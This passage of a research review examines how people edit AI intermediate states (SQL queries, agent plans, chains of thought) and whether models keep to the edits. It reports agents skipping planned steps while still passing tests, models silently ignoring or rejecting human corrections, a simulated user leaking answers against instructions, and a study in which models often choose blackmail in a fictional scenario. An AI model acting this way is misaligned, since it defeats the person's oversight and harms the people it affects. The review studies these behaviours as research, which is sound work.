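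Ipeirotis and Zheng also describe a 2023 experiment by Ning and colleagues that included the comparison missing from the STEPS study. Participants repaired generated queries by editing the SQL directly or by using special interfaces, one of which broke the query into steps. Overall, the interfaces did not significantly affect accuracy or speed, although non-experts found the step-by-step view more useful. Plain-English steps may therefore matter most to people who can't edit the SQL themselves.

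### Correction without a person

A language model can also correct intermediate queries by itself. In *MCI-SQL*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), the model breaks a difficult question into smaller ones, writes a query for each, runs it and revises it before continuing. For example, if a query returns nothing, the system suggests checking whether the database stores the number 40 as "0040".

On BIRD, the benchmark from which Ipeirotis and Zheng took their tasks, this raised accuracy from 69.4% to 71.1% when the system wrote one query per question, and from 71.1% to 72.9% when it wrote nine and chose the most common result. The simulated user of STEPS achieved much larger gains, but it was tested on a different benchmark and knew the correct query. The model in Wang and colleagues' system has only the question, its description of the database and the results of running each query. Error messages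 and empty results warn it that a query may be wrong, but it gets no such warning when a wrong query returns a plausible number.

### What exact execution guarantees

Let P be a program, T the data it runs on and E the interpreter. After a person edits the program, the data or both, the answer is E(P′, T′), where P′ and T′ are the program and data after the edit. No side channel can carry information from the old version into the answer. If the edited program expresses the question correctly, the data are correct and every step is a fixed function, the answer is correct. A learned predictor can still give a wrong answer when every concept has its true value.

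The guarantee applies only after the edit is in the program, so it doesn't cover the models that translate English steps into code. It also doesn't ensure that the program does what the person meant. In one of Ipeirotis and Zheng's tasks, participants had to find how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people using the language model submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name. The database ran the query as written and returned 39 authors instead of 21, because it also counted people with the surname Adams.

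The hint for this task had the opposite problem. It called for an exact match on "Adam", which excluded a hyphenated first name that the answer key included. Grading this task by the hint instead of the key would have added six correct answers to the study's total.

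## Experiments with editable plans for language-model agents

In a plan-then-execute system, a person can add, delete, split or rewrite the numbered steps a language model has drafted. A model then turns each step into an action, such as a call to a banking service with the currency and amount filled in. Unlike a database running a corrected query, the model can misread a step or leave part of it out.

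### An edit that never reaches the bank

One task in the experiment by He and colleagues shows how an edit can get lost. The user wants to make two currency trades, and the model's plan, slightly shortened, is:

1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct the foreign exchange transactions.
   - 2.1 Buy 10,000 euros.
   - 2.2 Sell 5,000 US dollars.

The system turns each main step into a single action, so it logs in, buys the euros and stops. If the user changes step 2.2 to sell 6,000 dollars, the plan on her screen matches what she wants, but the system still doesn't make the sale. To fix the plan, she has to split step 2 into two main steps.

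She can't repair it during execution either. If she checks each action as it comes up, she can replace the purchase with the sale, but she can't add a step for the other trade. One remedy, suggested by He and colleagues, is to show the predicted action beside each step while the person is still editing. In this case, she could have seen the problem then, because the step had two trades and the predicted action was a single purchase.

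### Editing the plan, checking the actions, or both

He and colleagues randomly assigned 248 participants to four groups. One group accepted both the plan and the actions as the model produced them. Another could edit the plan, a third could check and change each action, and the fourth could do both. Everyone worked on the same six tasks in a simulated environment and earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

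The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5. A plan that missed part of the task scored 1, and one that covered everything but put two actions in one step scored 2. Scores of 3 and 4 meant an action or a detail was wrong or missing, and 5 meant the plan was complete. They also recorded whether the actions achieved what the user asked for.

| Task | Original plan's score | Average score after editing | Success with neither | Success with checking only | Success with editing only | Success with both |
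|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

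Editing improved the currency plan but made plans worse on average, partly because three of the six plans already had the top score and could not improve. But editing did harm the alarm plan. The user wanted a 7:30 alarm every weekday except Thursday, when it should ring at 8 in the evening. The original plan was correct, and people who could edit it succeeded significantly less often than those who couldn't.

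Across all six tasks, the differences in success between the groups were not statistically significant. The group that could both edit and check had the highest success rate, but it was only two percentage points above that of the group that did neither.

Checking actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but when choosing among several itineraries, the model often picked one that conflicted with the request. A person could catch this only by comparing the choice with the original instructions, and most people didn't.

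He and colleagues also excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Just one of the original plans counted as low quality, so only people who could edit plans could have exceeded that limit. The exclusion therefore makes editing look slightly less harmful than it was.

The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, so its error rates are out of date. The model failed on about a third of the tasks that had a perfect plan, usually because it filled in a wrong detail or produced no valid action. Judging from the published averages, most of these failures came from the trip to Japan. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but they should also write better plans, and in this study people's edits to good plans did more harm than good.

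### Why people approved flawed plans

After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with a score of 5 or distrusted one with a lower score. On average, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four groups. Someone who trusted every original plan without reading it would also have scored 50%, because half of those plans had a score of 5.

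The results for individual tasks suggest that many people did something close to this. Between 75% and 97% of people in each group had calibrated trust on the three tasks with good plans, but only 3% to 27% did on the three with flawed plans. One participant wrote that they mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine". Being able to edit the plans made no consistent difference and didn't significantly change people's overall trust in the assistant.

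Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions increased effort. People who edited plans were also less confident in them, perhaps because looking closely gave them reasons to doubt.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, found hints that involving people in revising a plan can make them less critical of it. Their 30 participants judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. In one condition, participants chose a step from which the model should rewrite the plan, then judged the new version. They judged an average of 1.38 out of two plans correctly, compared with 1.52 when they couldn't ask for a rewrite, but their trust ended higher, at 4.45 compared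 with 3.85 on a seven-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the rewritten plans came from the same model as the originals.

### Shared planning in Magentic-UI

In the study by He and colleagues, participants couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that lets users do so. A lead model, the orchestrator, writes a plan and assigns each step either to the user or to an agent that browses the web, writes code or handles files.

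The user can edit the steps directly or describe a change in a message. The orchestrator then updates the plan and returns it for review, repeating this until the user accepts a plan. During execution, the orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is finished and whether the plan needs to change. Any new plan goes back to the user for approval. An edit can therefore get lost when the orchestrator rewrites the plan or when an agent carries out a step.

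Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of human help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, files and code. Language models simulated the user, commenting on the plan, answering requests for help, and supplying a final answer if the agents didn't produce one. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agents asked for help | Average requests in those tasks |
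|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with a written solution method | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The agents rarely asked for help, so these requests can explain only part of the gain. With the stronger model, they asked for help in about seven tasks but completed about 20 more tasks. The rest of the gain must have come from comments on plans, final answers that the simulated user supplied, or chance.

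The second simulated user sometimes supplied the final answer, which could account for much of the improvement with that user. It supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29, and the total gain was about 35 tasks. This user had a person's written method for solving each question, and the method often contained the answer. Mozannar and colleagues instructed it not to give the answer away, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks in which the agents produced a final answer. They don't report how much of the gain came from better plans.

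### What a simulated user leaves out

The experiment with o4-mini mainly shows that adding a better model improves the result. A developer could get a similar benefit by using the better model for the agents, without involving a person. The second simulated user already knew how to solve the problem, whereas an ordinary user may be delegating the task because she doesn't know how to do it or doesn't want to spend time finding out.

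Both simulated users also read every plan they received and answered every request. Participants in the study by He and colleagues overlooked flaws in short plans, even when offered a bonus for getting the plans right. A person who returns to a half-finished task after an hour might miss more.

Mozannar and colleagues consider their results with a simulated user a lower limit on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time instead of waiting for the agents to ask. This is true only if the person knows at least as much as the simulated user and pays as much attention.

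The test also leaves out ordinary users' knowledge of what they want, because a GAIA question has one correct answer regardless of the user's preferences. When Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza, most of them edited plans before execution, usually to add their own preferences, which a simulated user could not have supplied.

Several of these people found that the system followed their plans, but three complained that it hadn't incorporated their changes. Ten tried to change something while the system was running, with mixed results. Some also wanted to return to a completed step, correct it and continue from there, which the system didn't allow. The study had 12 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show whether editing plans improved the results.

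### How people revise plans for coding agents

Coding agents now commonly offer a plan mode, in which the agent reads the existing code and proposes changes before making any. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of reviewing such plans. Sixteen software developers each planned one new feature for a bookmark manager in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, and another in Waypoint, an editor that separates a plan into assumptions, decisions and checks. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

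In Waypoint, the developers could type directly into the plan but did so only twice. They left 56 comments for the agent to act on, changed eight of the checks and made one request about the whole plan. In the ordinary mode, they sent 29 messages and rejected three plans. They therefore left almost all the rewriting to the model. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer asked for nothing.

Many comments contained more than one point, and Felder and colleagues counted 137 separate points. The accepted plans reflected 111 of them. Another 14 needed only an answer, 10 were about the session rather than the plan, and two were lost. Requested changes therefore rarely failed to reach the plan.

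Developers using Waypoint made more requests about what the software should do (15 against 7) and about tests and evidence (20 against 6). They also spent longer on review and revision, averaging 18 minutes compared with 8. They were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes, but did no better in a short quiz about the code and the plan. As in the earlier studies, feeling ready to approve a plan didn't depend on understanding it better.

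Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten people about how they review plans at work. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or simply passed through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the code later. One of them spent less than five minutes on a plan and then checked the resulting code line by line.

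Data from deployed agents is much less specific. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* covers two months in which the company's engineers used an internal coding agent on 663 work items. The agent produced plans for 79% of these, and engineers approved 82% of the plans. Engineers may have edited some of the approved plans several times and others not at all.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. These figures don't distinguish objections to a plan from objections to finished code. There appear to be no published figures on how often users of deployed agents edit a plan before approving it.

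### Whether agents keep to a changed plan

Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without further help. They then traced 51 of the developers' requests that appeared in the plans and could be checked against the code, the tests or the agent's recorded actions. The agents followed 42 of these requests.

Agents followed 31 of 33 requests in Waypoint and 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. This doesn't show that the editor caused the difference, because Waypoint also instructed the agent to work through each check and record evidence for it, and the developers made different requests in the two conditions. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the ordinary mode concerned tests, a final review or working in small stages, which are easier to skip than a feature.

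The seventh shows that an agent can follow a change to the plan without achieving its purpose. A developer wanted to avoid editing 83 places in the code one by one, so the plan introduced a shared module that all of them would use. The agent created the module but connected only one place to it, then edited the others separately across 34 files.

Ordinary software tests didn't reveal any of this. All 32 implementations passed every test of the features in the original request, as did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. One of the 32 passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. Finding out whether an agent followed an edit requires checking for that specific edit.

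In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied the same question on a much larger scale, although researchers rather than users changed the plans. They examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. In other versions, the researchers removed a phase, added one, changed the order or removed the plan altogether.

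They scored each run on three measures between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, order is the share that first appear in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. The overall score is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

An agent that reproduces the bug before looking for the relevant code, but otherwise follows the standard plan, scores 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its compliance is about 0.91.

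The four models, which were smaller or older than those in the Waypoint study, responded differently to the same change. When the plan put the patch before the test that reproduces the bug, DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch. Devstral-small usually kept to the standard order, and its order score was 0.71 to 0.75. When the plan used the standard order and the model got regular reminders, Devstral-small scored at least 0.97.

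GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often still reproduced the bug after that phase was removed from the plan, though less consistently than when they had no plan. They weren't strictly disobeying the plan, since leaving a step out doesn't forbid it. To stop an agent from doing something, a person may have to forbid it in the plan instead of just deleting the step.

Deleting a useful step can also make an agent perform worse. Liu and colleagues found that agents could succeed less often with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse without the validation phase, because it used validation to find and repair bad patches. Deleting was also the most common operation among He and colleagues' participants, who could easily remove a step that only looked redundant.

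With all four models, agents fixed more bugs when Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan in the agent's input after every five actions. They suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate after it. If so, a user's edit would also lose influence, and repeating the edited plan might help to preserve it, but they tested reminders only with the standard plan.

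## Experiments that alter a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person can read and edit this text, so it too is an intermediate state. But the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and the question stays in its input. The model can therefore work out the answer again from the question, whatever the edited text contains, so the question acts like a side channel in a concept model.

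Most experiments follow the same steps:

1. Give the model a question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Cut the reasoning off at a chosen point.
3. Change, add or remove a step there.
4. Let the model continue from the altered text.
5. Compare the new answer with the original one.

Suppose a model is asked how many pens are left after someone buys three boxes of 12 and gives away six pens. The model writes 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 30. A researcher cuts the reasoning after the first step, changes 36 to 46, and has the model continue. The model may use the new number and answer 40. It may write 36 − 6 = 30 without mentioning the change. Or it may write "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36" and then answer 30.

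The developers of the strongest closed models don't let outsiders insert text into the models' reasoning, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of these are far weaker than the best current systems.

### Nine models and seven kinds of alteration

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered correct reasoning from nine open-weight models. They used 600 maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, keeping only those that every model had solved. They cut the reasoning at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes:

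- Two were harmless: adding a step written by another model, or paraphrasing all the reasoning so far.
- Two added noise: random characters, or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of some reasoning on another topic.

Each model then continued eight times from each altered text, and von Recum and colleagues counted the model as robust if at least five of the eight answers were right. Most models nearly always passed this test. In one comparison at the 30% mark, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed 65.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 99.3% for QwQ-32B. Early changes did more damage than late ones.

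The pass rate depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had started it. QwQ-32B passed 97.1% of the time when it continued the smallest model's altered reasoning, while the smallest model passed 67.1% of the time when it continued QwQ-32B's.

After a change, the models often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in reasoning that reached the right answer.

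Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It kept the meaning but removed most of the hedging. Only about 7% of the rewritten sentences expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, so a person who only rewords a model's reasoning could make the answer worse.

To test whether doubt itself helps models recover, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each change to the models' reasoning on the logic problems. This raised recovery by 7 to 21 percentage points when the change had led the models onto another topic, but by at most about three points after the other changes.

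Recovery also made the reasoning longer. A wrong step lengthened it by 58% on average, but one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, accounts for most of that, and the median increase was 16%. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it more, by a median of 158%.

Longer distractions are harder to recover from. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took a fifth of a model's reasoning about one question and inserted it into the model's reasoning about another. Average accuracy fell to 74.9% on maths problems that all 15 models tested had previously solved every time. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 on ordinary maths tests, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. The distraction lowered accuracy most when it was inserted at the start, before the model had restated the question.

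### Silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation

A correct answer after an alteration doesn't show how the model reached it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) therefore sorts what the model writes after the altered step into three types. In silent bypass, the model continues correctly without mentioning the altered step. In self-correction, it points out the error and repairs it. In error propagation, it reasons from the error and reaches a wrong answer.

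Researchers altered single steps in reasoning that had led the model Gemma-2-9B-IT to a correct answer. The problems came from GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Benchmark | Accuracy without alterations | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
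| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more often it followed the error. The original comparison did not separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of change, because only the school maths problems had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore ran two more tests. When they inserted false statements into the school maths, 6.5% of the errors spread to the answer. When they altered numbers in a hard arithmetic task, 64.5% did.

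Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, with error propagation rising from 12.4% on GSM8K to 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained specifically for reasoning, followed far fewer errors, at most 16.8%. This may help explain the high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found, since they tested reasoning models on problems the models could already solve.

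The split between silent bypass and self-correction is much less certain. A language model sorted the responses, and changing its instructions changed the share of recoveries labelled as silent bypass from 4.0% to 89.2%. The instructions that produced 89.2% gave labels closest to those of two human annotators, so most recoveries were probably silent.

The annotators also found that automatic scoring had marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. From a random sample, they estimated error propagation at 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K, so the trend remains but is less steep.

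A model that silently bypasses corrupted reasoning may still be using that reasoning rather than solving the question again. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some models, especially larger ones, still gave right answers when researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. However, models often restate the question as they begin to reason, so the remaining text may have contained enough to solve it again.

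### Deleting the reasoning

A more drastic test removes the reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, replaced it with an ellipsis in 50 correctly answered examples for each combination of five models and four tasks. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on the task of judging whether statements about sports were plausible, and in one of them 52% of the answers changed.

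Each question had two possible answers, so a model that guessed would keep its original answer half the time. A change in 20% of answers could therefore mean that as many as 40% had become guesses. Still, most answers evidently didn't depend on the written reasoning.

Models can follow reasoning even when they don't need it. When Cox and colleagues substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. Gemma 2 9B scored almost the same on that task with reasoning (87.8%) as without it (87.4%), so a test that only deleted the reasoning would have suggested that editing it has little effect.

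### Why recovery can be bad news for a person making corrections

Most of these experiments insert errors and count a return to the original answer as success. But a person overseeing a model wants to do the reverse, which is to replace a wrong step with a right one. In the pen example, suppose the model itself writes 3 × 12 = 46 and a person changes it to 36:

| Model's response | After someone inserts an error (36 → 46) | After someone makes a correction (46 → 36) |
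|---|---|---|
| Uses the new number | 40 (wrong) | 30 (right) |
| Silently keeps its own number | 30 (right) | 40 (wrong) |
| Objects and restores its own number | 30 (right) | 40 (wrong) |

A model that always returned to its own number would score perfectly on the first test and fail the second completely, while a model that reliably checked 3 × 12 would pass both. The two would give the same results on problems they had already solved, because their own numbers would be correct. High recovery rates therefore don't show whether a model would accept a correction.

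Models also seem to recover less often from their own mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's own first step is wrong, its final answer is usually wrong. One likely reason is that models make mistakes on problems they find hard, where checking a step may repeat the mistake.

### Inserting true corrections

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, inserted corrections into faulty reasoning. They used 334 competition maths problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 128 attempts. The same model compared its failed reasoning with a reference solution, found the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that contained the final answer, then had the model continue 32 times from several starting points.

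| Starting point | Right answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.10% | 40 |
| Reasoning before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Reasoning up to and including the error | 0.07% | 29 |
| Reasoning with the corrected step | 1.56% | 80 |
| Reasoning with a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

The correction made a correct answer about 22 times as likely, but more than 98% of continuations still failed. Removing the wrong step had almost no effect, so the benefit came from what the replacement added. Part of that benefit may have come from a hint about how to continue, since the model had the solution when it wrote the replacement.

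A person would also have to find the error. In the failed reasoning that Yang and colleagues examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

A failed attempt often has no single step to fix. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined failed attempts by a model that averaged 27.8% accuracy. Only 32.9% of the failures contained an identifiable false equation, and in about half of those it was the first step, so at most 16% of all failures had a correct beginning to keep. A model can get every calculation right and still fail because it calculated the wrong thing. When the model retried with a diagnosis of its error, it corrected 18.5% of failures, compared with 15.1% when it retried without one.

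Li and Goyal started a model's reasoning with part of a stronger model's correct reasoning, instead of using the stronger model to repair faulty reasoning. They chose problems that the model being helped had solved at most once in eight attempts. On maths problems that were hard for all ten models tested, no model solved more than 9.2%.

The models did better on their own sets of hard maths problems, solving 26.7% on average, but 18.6% of the inserted passages already contained the answer. Models sometimes rejected even these correct answers and reached wrong ones. The inserted passages helped more on the shared set of programming problems, where success ranged from 21% to 47%.

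A person may also need to correct the question. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, gave models problems with a wrong or missing detail and supplied the right information partway through the reasoning. In the pen example, the size of a box might first be given as 10 and later changed to 12. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. When it came 30% of the way through the reasoning, about 80% of the resulting errors occurred because the models doubted the new information and didn't use it.

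Adding brief guidance to the prompt removed the problem on two easier maths benchmarks and reduced it on harder maths and programming. A model's resistance to a correction therefore depends partly on whether it has reason to trust the source. When a sentence appears in the middle of the model's own reasoning, nothing indicates that a person wrote it.

### Ignoring an edit and rejecting it

If a model rejects a correction and states its reason, such as "Wait, the box holds 10 pens", the person can check the box and reply. If it silently keeps using 10, she sees her corrected step on the screen and may assume that the answer takes it into account. Jia and Mu's categories distinguish these two responses, but they applied the categories only to inserted errors.

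The reasoning a model writes may not be the real reason for its answer. Cox and colleagues altered models' internal activity to push them towards a wrong answer. Some models then invented facts to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. So even when the written reasoning is correct, the answer may not follow from it, whether a model or a person wrote the reasoning.

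An edit can also change the next few sentences without changing the outcome. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models often blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the model's reasoning. About 65% of the handwritten sentences shifted the model's immediate plan, 11% only drew an acknowledgement and 25% had no visible effect. The insertions hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail.

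Sentences with the same meaning reduced blackmail much more when the model had generated them itself at that point in its reasoning, and some kinds eliminated it entirely. An interface could therefore have the model propose several next steps for a person to choose from, instead of asking the person to write one. Removing a sentence was often not enough, because models tended to write the same idea again later.

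By contrast, *Thought Editing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that adding steering text during reasoning changed models' behaviour in five settings, including blackmail, and that inserting it at random points generally worked best. Models therefore don't simply disregard outside text, though neither experiment tested whether they accept a factual correction.

### Whether models notice that someone has edited their reasoning

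A model might treat an edit differently if it recognised that someone had tampered with its reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open-weight models could detect such tampering. They altered half of the examples and asked the models which ones. Even when warned that changes were possible, the models did only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly so. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

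The models were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. When Napa and colleagues told them that a change had been made and asked where it was, they found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one benchmark. They located deleted or paraphrased steps only a few per cent of the time.

These results are compatible with the frequent expressions of doubt that von Recum and colleagues observed. A model can write "wait" because a step looks wrong, without recognizing that someone else wrote it. In one of their examples, a model responded to a correct step from another model with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and then used the step. A model may therefore not notice that a true correction is an edit if it fits the surrounding text, but the model can still question its content.

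### Editing descriptions of a model's internal state

Another approach edits a description of the model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. In *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), one trained component turns that activity into a short text, which includes a prediction of what the model will write next. A second component turns text back into a pattern of activity. Vitenko edits the prediction, converts the original and edited texts into patterns of activity, and adds the difference between them to the model's activity.

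When the model is about to question its work, Vitenko replaces the predicted doubt with a prediction that it will continue the calculation. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, one such edit lowered the chance of doubt in the next paragraph from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random change of the same size lowered it only to 94.1%. The opposite edit, made before an ordinary paragraph, raised the chance from 8.8% to 35.1%.

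Vitenko then averaged 35 such edits from one piece of reasoning and applied the average at paragraph breaks on other problems. On GSM8K, this shortened the model's output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 7.0 points across four model sizes, possibly because the method also removed checks that the models needed.

So far, these edits have changed how a model reasons but have not corrected a fact. The descriptions are also unreliable. One quoted a sentence the model had never written. When the second component rebuilt the model's activity from descriptions of its reasoning, it captured only about 30% of the variation, compared with 63% for web pages and chats. A person could therefore edit a description exactly as she intended and still change something else in the model.
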